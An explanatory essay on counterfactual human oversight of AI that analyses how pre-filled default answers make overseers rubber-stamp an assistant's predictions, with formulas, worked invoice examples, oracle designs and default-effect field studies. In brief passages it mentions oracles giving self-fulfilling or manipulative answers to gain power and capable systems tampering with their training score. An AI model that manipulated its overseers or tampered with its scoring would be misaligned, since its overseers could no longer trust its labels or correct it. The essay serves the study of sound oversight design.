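# Default answers and rubber-stamping in counterfactual human oversight

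## Counterfactual oversight and the pre-filled answer

Counterfactual oversight is a way of supervising an AI system without having a person review every decision. The system predicts what a human overseer would say about each case and acts on that prediction. A real overseer answers only a small random share of cases, and the system learns from those answers to predict better. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed the idea in blog posts in the mid-2010s. Because the system learns from so few human answers, it matters a good deal how people arrive at them. If the system's prediction is already filled in on the form, an overseer may accept it without thinking, and the system then learns from its own prediction instead of a human's judgment.

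For example, an assistant program might pay a small company's bills. A supplier has invoiced the company €4,800 for ten crates of glassware, but two crates arrived broken, so the company owes only €3,840. The bookkeeper is the overseer, the person whose judgment the assistant should follow. The question is whether the assistant may send a payment, and for how much.

### Christiano's proposal

In the post preserved on Arbital as *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano began with three familiar kinds of supervision. A fully autonomous assistant pays bills with nobody watching. With a human in the loop, the assistant pays what the bookkeeper tells it to pay. With a human on the loop, it pays on its own while the bookkeeper watches and can override it. Christiano added a human in the *counterfactual* loop, where the assistant does what the bookkeeper would have told it to do if it had asked.

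Each time the assistant needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, the assistant sends the bookkeeper the invoice and any other relevant information, and the bookkeeper gives a judgment; otherwise it consults nobody. In both cases, the assistant predicts what the bookkeeper would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. The bookkeeper's real answer therefore does not decide the payment, and may arrive long after the payment has been made. It is used to train the predictor, the part of the system that forecasts the overseer's answers.

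Counterfactual oversight needs only a predictor that can answer conditional questions, not one that can reason about events that never happened. As long as the predictor cannot tell which way the coin will fall, "what would she have said?" is equivalent to "given heads, what will she say?", which any useful predictor can handle.

Christiano gave two reasons to prefer a predicted human to a present one. The first was that human time is scarce. People are expensive and slow, while machines make many decisions quickly, so one person can oversee a great many machines only if each consults that person rarely. The second was that a person consulted so rarely can spend minutes or hours on a conclusion that the machine reached in seconds. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, illustrated this with an amateur chess player studying a stronger player's move, who needs a few hours rather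 than a few minutes to go through the alternatives and understand it. Since nobody is waiting for the reply, the overseer could even be a group of people, and Christiano mentioned a whole democracy as the extreme case.

He also asked why the coin should ever come up heads. One reason was to keep the overseer in practice, which he thought a very weak requirement because one person could review a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. The other was to provide data for predicting the overseer's answers. A sophisticated predictor can learn a lot from indirect evidence, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" will expect an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor can't do this and may need regular answers from the overseer.

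A small grant supported the work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced on 1 July 2015 that it had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) lists Christiano's share as $50,000, awarded in the 2015 round; 2023 is the date of the web page. The posts are harder to date because the Arbital copies are undated. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano credited the institute's grant, and he last updated the blog's index on 2 February 2016.

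### What random sampling guarantees

In a follow-up post on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that the scheme is less odd than it looks. Developers usually build a learning system by collecting labelled examples, training on them and deploying the result. The world then tends to drift away from the examples, and the examples tend to contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. If overseers had labelled only large invoices, for example, the assistant might handle small ones quite differently. The usual remedies are to keep collecting labels after deployment and to make the labelled cases as much like the real ones as possible.

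Counterfactual oversight applies both remedies as fully as possible. Any case may become a training case, and the draw happens after the system has made its decision. Christiano claimed a formal guarantee that, if the system cannot predict the draw, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases it acts on. A system that behaves well on the first must therefore behave well on the second. He thought this was more than most applications would need, and doubted that anyone would ever have to use a cryptographic random number generator to pick training cases. The scheme was useful because it showed that the extreme case has an almost perfectly robust solution that takes fairly few resources.

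Counterfactual oversight also changed his broader view that training by humans could only supply extra information to a system whose goals came from somewhere else. It largely removed the narrow versions of that worry and made human-anchored AI look more workable. In human-anchored AI, correct behaviour is whatever actual or predicted human judgments define it to be.

The guarantee depends on random selection. In Kumar's 2016 profile, Christiano described a method in which researchers instead review the decisions where feedback would most reduce their uncertainty. This yields more information per hour of human time, but the reviewed cases are then unusual by design, so good behaviour on them no longer automatically carries over to the rest.

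The guarantee covers which cases reach the overseer, but not what the overseer does with them. Yudkowsky (2015) raised a difficulty of this kind about a related scheme, in which the system simulates most of its questions to a human. A person who has not lived through the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from a person who has. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, stated the most important condition here, which is that whoever labels a case may look at the question, but the system's output must not influence the label. A pre-filled answer breaks that condition in every case where the overseer is consulted.

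### How much rests on one answer

A rate of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so each consulted answer represents about 100,000 decisions on average. Because consultation is random, there is a 37% chance that no answer is consulted in a given run of 100,000 decisions.

Suppose that assistants like the one in the example handle ten million payments a month across many companies, and the coin selects about 100 of them for human review. If an overseer spends 20 minutes on each, the month's oversight takes about 33 hours. The scheme is attractive because reviewing every payment with the same care would take about 3.3 million hours. But those 100 human answers are also the month's whole training signal for the predictor, so one careless click makes up 1% of it and represents 100,000 payments, just as a careful answer would.

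A decent predictor will not copy a single slip onto 100,000 payments. It pools many answers, and slips in different directions partly cancel. Accepted defaults do not cancel in this way, because each of them leans towards whatever the predictor already says. (The formula for the recorded answers comes with the theory in the next section.)

Uncommon cases are even more exposed. If one invoice in 10,000 involves broken goods, the ten million monthly payments include 1,000 such invoices, and at Christiano's example rate an overseer will see one of them about every eight years. A strong predictor could rely on evidence from elsewhere, as with the remark about the boxes, but a weak one should consult the overseer far more often. Either way, there are few direct answers about broken crates, so it matters that none is wasted.

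### The temptation to fill in the answer

In Christiano's posts, the overseer receives the relevant context and gives feedback. The posts do not propose pre-filled answers, and nothing in them suggests that the context includes the system's forecast of the feedback. A designer might add a pre-filled answer later.

The system already computes a forecast on every coin flip, so showing it takes no extra work. Showing it could also reduce the time needed for each answer. If a careful judgment takes 20 minutes and an approval takes five seconds, an hour of the bookkeeper's time yields three judgments or 720 approvals, and the approvals appear in a database as 720 labels.

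Pre-filling the answer saves almost no time at Christiano's example rate, since 20 minutes of human time spread over 100,000 decisions is about a hundredth of a second per decision. A weak predictor might need a rate of one in 100, which is 12 seconds per decision, and the saving then starts to look worthwhile. The pressure to pre-fill is therefore greatest when the predictor is still weak and its answers most need checking.

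A better argument for showing the overseer something is that some cases are too hard to judge without help. The project summary from the Future of Life Institute set two problems for the research: preventing harm from wrong predictions of the operator, and letting the operator give meaningful oversight in domains "too complex for them to reason about unaided". Christiano told Kumar that evaluators would eventually have to enlist other AI systems. But help need not include a suggested answer. A program that sets the delivery note next to the invoice and highlights the mismatch helps the bookkeeper judge, while a box that already contains €4,800 makes it easier to skip judging. From here on, "the unaided answer" means what the overseer would say without seeing any suggested answer, even if tools helped them with the evidence.

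Suggesting an answer removes much of the scheme's advantage. The rare consultations were meant to get long, careful thought from the bookkeeper, and a five-second approval involves none. The predictor also now forecasts what she will do with a form on which the assistant has already written €4,800, which is much easier than forecasting what she thinks the company owes.

Default answers also weaken Christiano's way of diagnosing failures. He wrote that, with a strong predictor, one can trace any failure either to the predictor or to something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. When the overseer accepts the predictor's answers, these two causes are hard to separate, because the wrong prediction causes the human error. He also suggested deciding when to rely on the AI by recording the circumstances of a decision and testing whether the AI or a human deciding quickly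 better predicts the result of extended deliberation. If the recorded deliberation consists of accepted defaults, the AI will win that test easily, however good or bad its judgment is.

### Five interfaces

Designers can put the payment question to the bookkeeper in at least five ways, which the table lists from least to most pressure towards the assistant's own answer. A default answer stands unless the overseer changes it.

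| Interface | What the bookkeeper sees | Least effort, and what it records |
|---|---|---|
| Blank form | The documents and an empty box for the amount | Skipping the question; no answer |
| Suggestion beside a blank form | The same, with "Suggested: €4,800" next to the empty box | Copying the figure; €4,800 |
| Pre-filled but editable answer | A box that already contains €4,800 | Pressing "submit"; €4,800 |
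| Approve/reject button | "Send €4,800?" and two buttons | Pressing "approve"; €4,800 |
| Silence counted as approval | A notice that €4,800 will go out at 5 p.m. unless she objects | Doing nothing; €4,800 |

The blank form is an active choice design, which has no default, so the person must come up with an answer. It is the only one of the five designs in which the response that takes the least effort can't be mistaken for a judgment. When a suggestion appears beside the box, the bookkeeper still has to type something, so the suggestion isn't a default, but it does give her a number to start from. When silence counts as approval, nobody can tell from the record whether she even opened the message.

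One could argue about the order of the third and fourth rows. Rejecting takes one click, while editing an amount takes several. The approve/reject button ranks higher here because it leaves her nowhere to write €3,840. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, makes the restriction plain. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines a human oversight policy, in its simpler form, as a function

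ρ: X × Y × Z → {accept, reject},

where X is the set of cases, Y the set of machine outputs and Z the overseer's additional expertise. A blank form corresponds to a different function, X × Z → Y: the machine's output is not among the inputs, and the result is a full answer. The bookkeeper who rejects €4,800 has told the predictor that it was wrong without telling it what would have been right. Coding agents that ask permission before running a command use this kind of button, and they get a section of their own later.

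### What can happen to the overseer's judgment

Four terms describe what suggested answers do to people, and writers often use them loosely.

The default effect is how much more often people give an answer when it is the default than when it is not. If 10 bookkeepers in 100 would write €4,800 on a blank form, and 45 in 100 leave that amount unchanged when it is pre-filled, the default effect is 35 percentage points. This figure does not show what any bookkeeper was thinking.

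Rubber-stamping is approving something without forming your own judgment. The bookkeeper does this when she presses "submit" without opening the delivery note. In the notation above, she is following a constant function that returns "accept" for every case and every machine output. The definition of an oversight policy allows such a function.

With anchoring, by contrast, she does form a judgment, but it is biased towards a value she has already seen. With €4,800 in view, she reads the delivery note, remembers that some of the glass was broken, and decides that the damage probably amounted to one crate. She writes €4,320, so the record shows a correction, but one that is too small.

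Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, and its distinguishing feature is that the person accepts the output because she trusts the machine too much. The bookkeeper assumes that the assistant has already compared the invoice with the delivery note, though she would not have assumed this of a new clerk. The bias does not require a default, since she may copy a suggestion into an empty box for the same reason. It can lead her to rubber-stamp the machine's figure, or to examine the documents but still give the figure too much weight.

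Leaving a wrong suggestion in place, for any of these reasons, is undercorrection. The record alone seldom shows which reason applies. If all ten crates had arrived intact, a bookkeeper who checked everything and one who checked nothing would both have left €4,800 in the box, and the predictor would have received the same label from each.

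## Theory: what a model learns when its own answer is the default

A simple model of an overseer facing a pre-filled answer needs two numbers. One is the acceptance offset, δ, which is the probability that she accepts the default without judging the case. The other is her unaided agreement, p, which is the probability that she would have given the same answer on a blank form. With probability 1 − δ she does judge the case, and the model assumes that she then answers exactly as she would have with no default in view. The share of recorded answers that match the default is therefore

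recorded agreement = δ + (1 − δ)p.

She records any other answer only when she judges the case herself, so that answer's share is multiplied by 1 − δ. If 60% of bookkeepers would write €3,840 on a blank form and δ is 0.4, only 36% write it when the box already contains €4,800. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) fitted almost the same formula to people labelling images in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*.

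Recorded disagreement is whatever is left over, (1 − δ)(1 − p). Dividing it by the unaided disagreement, 1 − p, gives the surviving judgment, s:

s = 1 − δ = (1 − recorded agreement) / (1 − p).

In the earlier example, the default raised the number of bookkeepers answering €4,800 from 10 in 100 to 45, so s is 55/90, or 0.61, and δ is 0.39. The default effect of 35 percentage points depends heavily on p. If 90 of the 100 would have written €4,800 anyway, the same δ would produce a default effect of only about 4 points. This makes s better for comparing studies.

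Economists who study news and advertising use the same arithmetic. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. If the default is the message, the persuasion rate is δ. Jun and Lee prove that the two percentages are enough to calculate it, provided that the message deters nobody. That condition could fail here, because a bookkeeper who distrusts the assistant might reject a figure she would have written herself. For such cases, *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives only an upper and a lower bound. If 10 bookkeepers in 100 would write €4,800 on their own and 45 in 100 accept it as the default, the persuasion rate lies between 39% and 50%. At the upper end, all ten reject the default and 45 of the other 90 accept it.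 An s of 0.61 would then overstate how much judgment survived.

δ can also vary from case to case. The bookkeeper may approve small invoices without reading them but read large ones. The measured s is then a weighted average of 1 − δ, with more weight on cases that would have drawn more disagreement.

### Yes/no answers can lock in

Suppose the assistant asks whether to withhold part of a payment, and for one kind of invoice it wrongly defaults to "no". Suppose also that the predictor learns in the plainest possible way, by taking the more common recorded answer for that kind of invoice as its next default. The wrong default then survives retraining whenever

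δ + (1 − δ)p > 1/2, which is the same as p > (1/2 − δ)/(1 − δ).

| Acceptance offset δ | The wrong default survives if unaided agreement exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 17% (one sixth) |
| 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose that δ = 0.4, so 40% of bookkeepers accept the default "no" without looking, and that 80% would answer "yes" on a blank form. "No" then gets 52% of the recorded answers, with 40 points from those who never looked and 12 from those who judged the case and agreed. The assistant therefore keeps "no" as its default, and "no" gets 52% again in the next round. When δ is exactly one half, the wrong default stays in place if any of the overseers who judge the case agree with it. When δ is above one half, it stays in place even if all of them reject it.

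Collecting more answers in each round makes the lock-in firmer, because it reduces the sampling noise that might flip the default to the correct answer. With 100 answers in a round, "yes" gets a majority by chance about 31% of the time. The default then flips to "yes", recorded agreement with it is 88%, and the correct answer locks in. With 10,000 answers in a round, the chance of this is about one in 30,000.

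With more than two possible answers, the default only has to be recorded more often than the most popular alternative, so it can win even when δ is below one half. Suppose everyone who judges the case rejects the default, with 60% choosing one correction and 40% another. If δ is 0.4, the default makes up 40% of the record and the corrections make up 36% and 24%.

A designer who knows δ can invert the formula, as Schmarje and colleagues do to correct their image labels. If recorded agreement is 52% and δ = 0.4, then (0.52 − 0.4)/0.6 gives the true rate of 20%. But dividing by 1 − δ also magnifies sampling error. At δ = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in recorded agreement becomes an error of ten points in the estimate of p.

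### Amounts recover, but slowly

Amounts behave differently, provided that the predictor learns an average. If the form shows a predicted amount ŷ and overseers would write h unaided, the recorded amounts average

δŷ + (1 − δ)h.

The retrained predictor puts this average in the box next time. Its error was ŷ − h and is now δ(ŷ − h), so each retraining shrinks the error to δ times its previous value.

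For the glassware invoice, the assistant's €4,800 is €960 too high. If δ is 0.9, the recorded amounts average €4,704 and the next error is €864. Removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9 below 0.1. At δ = 0.5 it takes four rounds. A wrong yes/no default at the same δ can be permanent.

The recovery depends on averaging. Out of 100 forms, 90 contain €4,800 and ten contain €3,840; none contains the mean, €4,704. A predictor trained to minimise squared error learns this mean and so moves gradually towards the right amount. One trained to minimise absolute error learns the median, which is €4,800 whenever δ is above one half, so the wrong amount persists, just as "no" did. A language model that writes out the most likely figure has the same problem.

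The recovery also depends on what happens to old answers. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, assume for simplicity that each model learns only from the decisions of the previous period, and the figure of 22 rounds rests on the same assumption. If a company instead keeps every answer it has collected and weights them all equally, the early batches, which contain most of the original error, stay in the average permanently. With batches of equal size, removing 90% of the error then takes 32 rounds at δ = 0.5 and about five billion at δ = 0.9.

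Each round also needs at least one relevant case. At Christiano's example rate, the human is consulted on an invoice for broken goods once every eight years, so 22 rounds would take about 180 years.

### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Suppose a company reports that its overseers accept 95% of the assistant's proposals. Every row of this table produces that figure:

| Unaided agreement p | Acceptance offset δ | Surviving judgment s |
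|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the top row, overseers check everything and the assistant is nearly always right. In the bottom row, they skip 95% of the cases and reject every default they consider. A 95% acceptance rate could also occur with no review at all, for example if a bookkeeper rejected every twentieth invoice without opening any.

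Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that the rate at which people accept an AI's recommendations is a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their final accuracy on a yes/no question can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. When both rates are 95%, the same reasoning gives a narrower range, from 90%, where overseers catch none of the wrong defaults, to 100%, where they catch them all.

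Most acceptances provide no evidence about reliance, because the overseer would have given the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer given that it differs from her own, and leaves it undefined where the two agree. In the simple model, this probability is δ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases of agreement from its reliance measures for the same reason.

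A patient analyst might hope to extract δ from the company's logs. In general this is impossible, as Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show for any predictor whose output is a fixed function of the case. The same invoice always arrives with the same default, so the logs contain no instance of the bookkeeper facing that invoice with a different figure in the box. Nothing separates the effect of the invoice from the effect of the default. Random variation in the predictions removes the obstacle, as long as the company stores each prediction next to the answer. (Hiding the default from a random share of overseers is one way of providing such variation, and a later section explains how to estimate s from it.)

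Accuracy scores have the same problem if the company grades its predictor against the recorded answers. At δ = 0.9, a default that every careful overseer would reject still matches 90% of those answers.

### What random sampling still guarantees

Christiano's guarantee about random sampling still holds. A predictor that forecasts the overseer's recorded answers well on the invoices she was consulted on will also forecast well what she would have recorded on the rest.

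But with a pre-filled form, she gives those answers *after seeing the prediction*, so more than one prediction can be correct. In the yes/no example, 52% of the recorded answers are "no" when "no" is the default, and 88% are "yes" when "yes" is the default. Whichever answer the system predicts, most of the recorded answers match it. The system then acts on that answer in the other 99,999 cases, which no human sees.

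Such a prediction is self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the subject, gives an example from medicine. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the hospital's records, whether or not treatment could have saved the patient.

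### Scoring only the hidden answers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. If it is rewarded for correct answers, it might choose answers that are self-fulfilling or that manipulate its readers into giving it more power. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design that avoids self-fulfilling answers (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). A random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the answer against the true outcome. When there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero.

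The reward is I × S(F, o). Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The answer with the highest expected reward is the expected value of F *given an erasure*. Since nobody reads the answer after an erasure, the answer cannot affect F. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a diagram in which hiding the answer cuts the arrow from the answer to the world.

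Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned a fixed base profit. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a base profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network learned only from erased rounds. Its error fell to zero on those rounds but not on public ones, because it was estimating what profits would have been without its influence.

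Repeated retraining on the public rounds instead would have moved the prediction for that company toward 10.5. That prediction is self-confirming, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but it is 75% too high because the weights add up to 1.3. For the pre-filled amounts above, the weights δ and 1 − δ add up to one, so the only self-confirming amount is the overseer's own, as long as δ is below one.

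Dai described the design in ordinary machine learning terms, as supervised learning that never stops, on randomly chosen cases, with labels that the system's output has not influenced. An erasure means that the current case has become a training case. On this reading, Christiano's scheme is a counterfactual oracle that answers "what would the overseer say?". Armstrong's oracle is scored only when nobody has read its answer. A pre-filled form reverses this condition, because the predictor behind it is scored only on answers that somebody has read.

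Hiding the answer on one form may not be enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer has been erased, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people have read the second's answer. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's form might be blank while a rival assistant's estimate is open in another window. If both assistants learned from similar records, the bookkeeper's label is less independent than it looks.

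Dai also came to doubt his claim that supervised training with independent labels rules out both self-confirming predictions and tampering with the score. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, and that a sufficiently capable system might find a way to interfere with it. Dai concluded that the system would have to minimise its error while behaving as if it had no influence on the label, and that training might not reliably produce such a system. This concern applies to systems much more capable than a bill-paying assistant. For that assistant, the blank form deals with the ordinary way it could influence the label.

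### Where retraining settles

A branch of machine learning theory covers predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the borrower to repay. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped create returns the same model.

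Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining reaches a single stable point, whatever the starting model. It requires ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For pre-filled amounts and squared error, γ equals β and ε is δ. The theorem then reproduces the earlier result, in which each round multiplies the error by δ, so the error shrinks toward zero for any δ below one.

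Yes/no defaults do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The default flips when the predicted share of "no" answers crosses one half, so a tiny change in the model at that point causes a large jump in the data, which no finite ε can cover. If δ = 0.4 and 20% of people would answer "no" unaided, there are two stable points. The predictor can forecast 52% "no" and show "no" as the default, or forecast 12% and show "yes", and either way the recorded share matches the forecast exactly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with an abrupt switch in the opposite direction, where the outcome always contradicts the forecast and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This would happen if bookkeepers rejected whatever the assistant proposed.

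A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best available model, even by the model's own loss. And the best-scoring model may not be the one an overseer would want. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With suitable numbers, the coin would come up heads 70% of the time if the prediction had no influence. The stable prediction is 75%, and the prediction with the lowest average error is 83%, because pushing the coin towards heads makes it easier to predict. A system that took its own influence into account would therefore exaggerate the chance of heads, whereas counterfactual oversight seeks the uninfluenced 70%.

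Sühr and colleagues bring this distinction into the theory by keeping the true answer to each problem fixed and letting only the human labels shift. A curve relates the quality of a model to the quality of the decisions people make with its help. Retraining settles at a point where the two are equal. The curve may have several such points, some much better than others. A company that sees only the human labels cannot tell which point it is approaching, or even whether its models are getting better or worse.

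They also treat a process as settled once the changes are too small for the company to care about, which matters a lot when δ is high. At δ = 0.9, the first retraining on the glassware invoice reduces the prediction error by €96. If the company ignores changes of less than €100, it will conclude that the predictor has finished learning, even though €864 of the error remains.

### When the default informs the overseer

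A defender of pre-filled answers could object that the model counts every missing disagreement as lost judgment. The assistant may have read a clause in the supplier's contract that the bookkeeper forgot. If the pre-filled figure prompts her to look again and she changes her mind for a good reason, disagreement falls, and s with it, even though her judgment has improved.

The objection is sound, and the overall value of s cannot answer it. Splitting the cases by whether the default was right can. Imagine 1,000 invoices with 900 right defaults and 100 wrong ones:

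| | Blank form | Default accepted without judging half the time | Default informs the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the 900 right defaults | 90 | 45 | 5 |
| Disagreements with the 100 wrong defaults | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| All disagreements | 170 | 85 | 85 |

Overall, s is 0.5 whether the overseer accepts half the defaults without thinking or learns something useful from them. Unthinking acceptance removes the same fraction of sound and mistaken disagreements, while useful information removes only the mistaken ones. When the default is wrong, s is therefore 0.5 for the overseer who accepts without thinking and 1 for the one who learns from the default.

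Guo and colleagues draw a related distinction between two losses. They compare real decision-makers with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. The discrimination loss is the shortfall against this ideal, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. The reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too seldom.

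*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the split matters in practice. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. Final accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but the richer display had mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI, not better informed. The share who followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share who overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

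The drop in overrides of wrong advice is the less certain half of that result, because a test across all four versions of the display found no clear difference. A comparison that pooled the versions with and without explanations did find a clear drop, from 41.9% to 35.8%, when the separate verdicts were shown. Everyone in the experiment saw some advice, so these figures compare displays and do not measure s.

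The gain in accuracy also depended on the AI being right so often. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, their accuracy would have been about 56% with either display. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, the richer display would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%. A weak predictor early in training is closer to these cases.

Making the split requires knowing which defaults were right. For an invoice, the supplier's later credit note may show this. Human-anchored AI has no such outside standard, because "right" there means whatever a careful human would judge. The defaults then have to be checked against the answers of people who worked through the same cases without seeing the defaults.

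## Field studies of defaults: savings, tax forms and medical orders

Field studies of defaults rarely include people who answered without seeing one. Most compare two opposite defaults: some people are in a scheme unless they opt out, and others are out unless they opt in. The simple model still applies. Suppose a share q of people would say yes if someone just asked them. They accept a default "yes" without judging with probability δ_yes, and a default "no" with probability δ_no. The opt-out group then says yes more often than the opt-in group by

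(1 − q)δ_yes + qδ_no.

This is an average of the two acceptance offsets, weighted by the share of people who would disagree with each default. If the offsets are equal, the gap is δ. Two of the studies below also asked people directly, and in both, the offsets look far from equal.

### Retirement saving

The best-known evidence comes from the 401(k), an American workplace savings account funded from employees' salaries. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, followed a large company that began enrolling new employees automatically in 1998, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they chose otherwise. Of the employees hired under this rule, 86% were saving, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. The average offset was therefore at least 0.37. Many of the new savers kept both the 3%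 rate and the fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

The effect on how much people end up saving is much smaller. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated an average gain of 0.6% of income, whereas the methods used in earlier studies would have given 2.6%.

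Several things reduce the gain. Employees outside the automatic plans gradually raised their own contributions and closed much of the gap. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Employees also refused the automatic increases more often than earlier work had suggested. An estimate that about 85% accept them was based mostly on who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could observe contributions directly, contributions rose for 43% of employees on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was 60% to 63% in plans run by Vanguard, a large administrator. Even with those rates, the gain at firms with automatic increases is only about 1% of income.

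These corrections matter less for oversight than for pensions. Savers have years to undo a default, and much of the erosion in its effect comes from people adjusting their savings or changing jobs. A consulted overseer submits the form once, and the predictor learns from it. The relevant figure for oversight is therefore the share of people who keep the default when they first see it. If anything, the overseer has less reason than a saver to revisit the form. An employee eventually notices a smaller pay packet, but in Christiano's scheme the overseer's answer does not decide the payment, so she may never learn that she approved the wrong amount.

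### Organ donation

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared European countries that presume consent to organ donation with countries that ask people to sign up. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that rates of registered consent are in the high 90s, in percent, where people have to opt out and in the 10s where they have to opt in. Actual donation also depends on hospitals and on what families say, and Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presuming consent raised it by only about 16%.

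Their paper also reported an online experiment with 161 people, which is more useful here because one group had no default and had to choose. In that group, 79% agreed to be donors, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate. Measured against the group with no default, surviving judgment is 0.86 when the default was to donate (18% declined, against 21%) but only 0.53 when the default was not to donate (42% agreed, against 79%). Both figures are rough because the sample was small, and the participants were not actually registering as donors.

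### The average effect and publication bias

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons with a yes/no outcome, it moved them by about 27 percentage points, an average offset of 0.27. The effect did not differ detectably between laboratory and field studies, or between choices with and without real money.

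Results varied widely around this average. In 46 of the comparisons the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it had the opposite effect. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between the results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices.

A larger dispute concerns nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, according to the research methods blog Data Colada. But journals tend to publish striking results more often than weak ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this by averaging over many models of how results are selected for publication.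 The estimate fell to 0.04, and the data were about equally probable with and without an average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a different correction and found an average within about 0.01 of zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

That leaves the question open for defaults. Mertens and colleagues classed them with nudges that alter the structure of a choice, and for that group the correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12 (interval 0 to 0.43). When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, they got 0.23, and the data were then three times as probable with an effect as without one. For the studies of financial choices, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero. Yet payroll records show participation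 rising by tens of percentage points under automatic enrolment, which is a financial default. Either most of the financial studies in the pool tested other kinds of nudge, or the correction is too severe. Jachimowicz and colleagues, who looked only at defaults, found signs that the literature was missing some *larger* effects, although their test is unreliable when results vary this much.

Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all, arguing that the result means very little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation was an important issue. Their analysis had found evidence of it in almost every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

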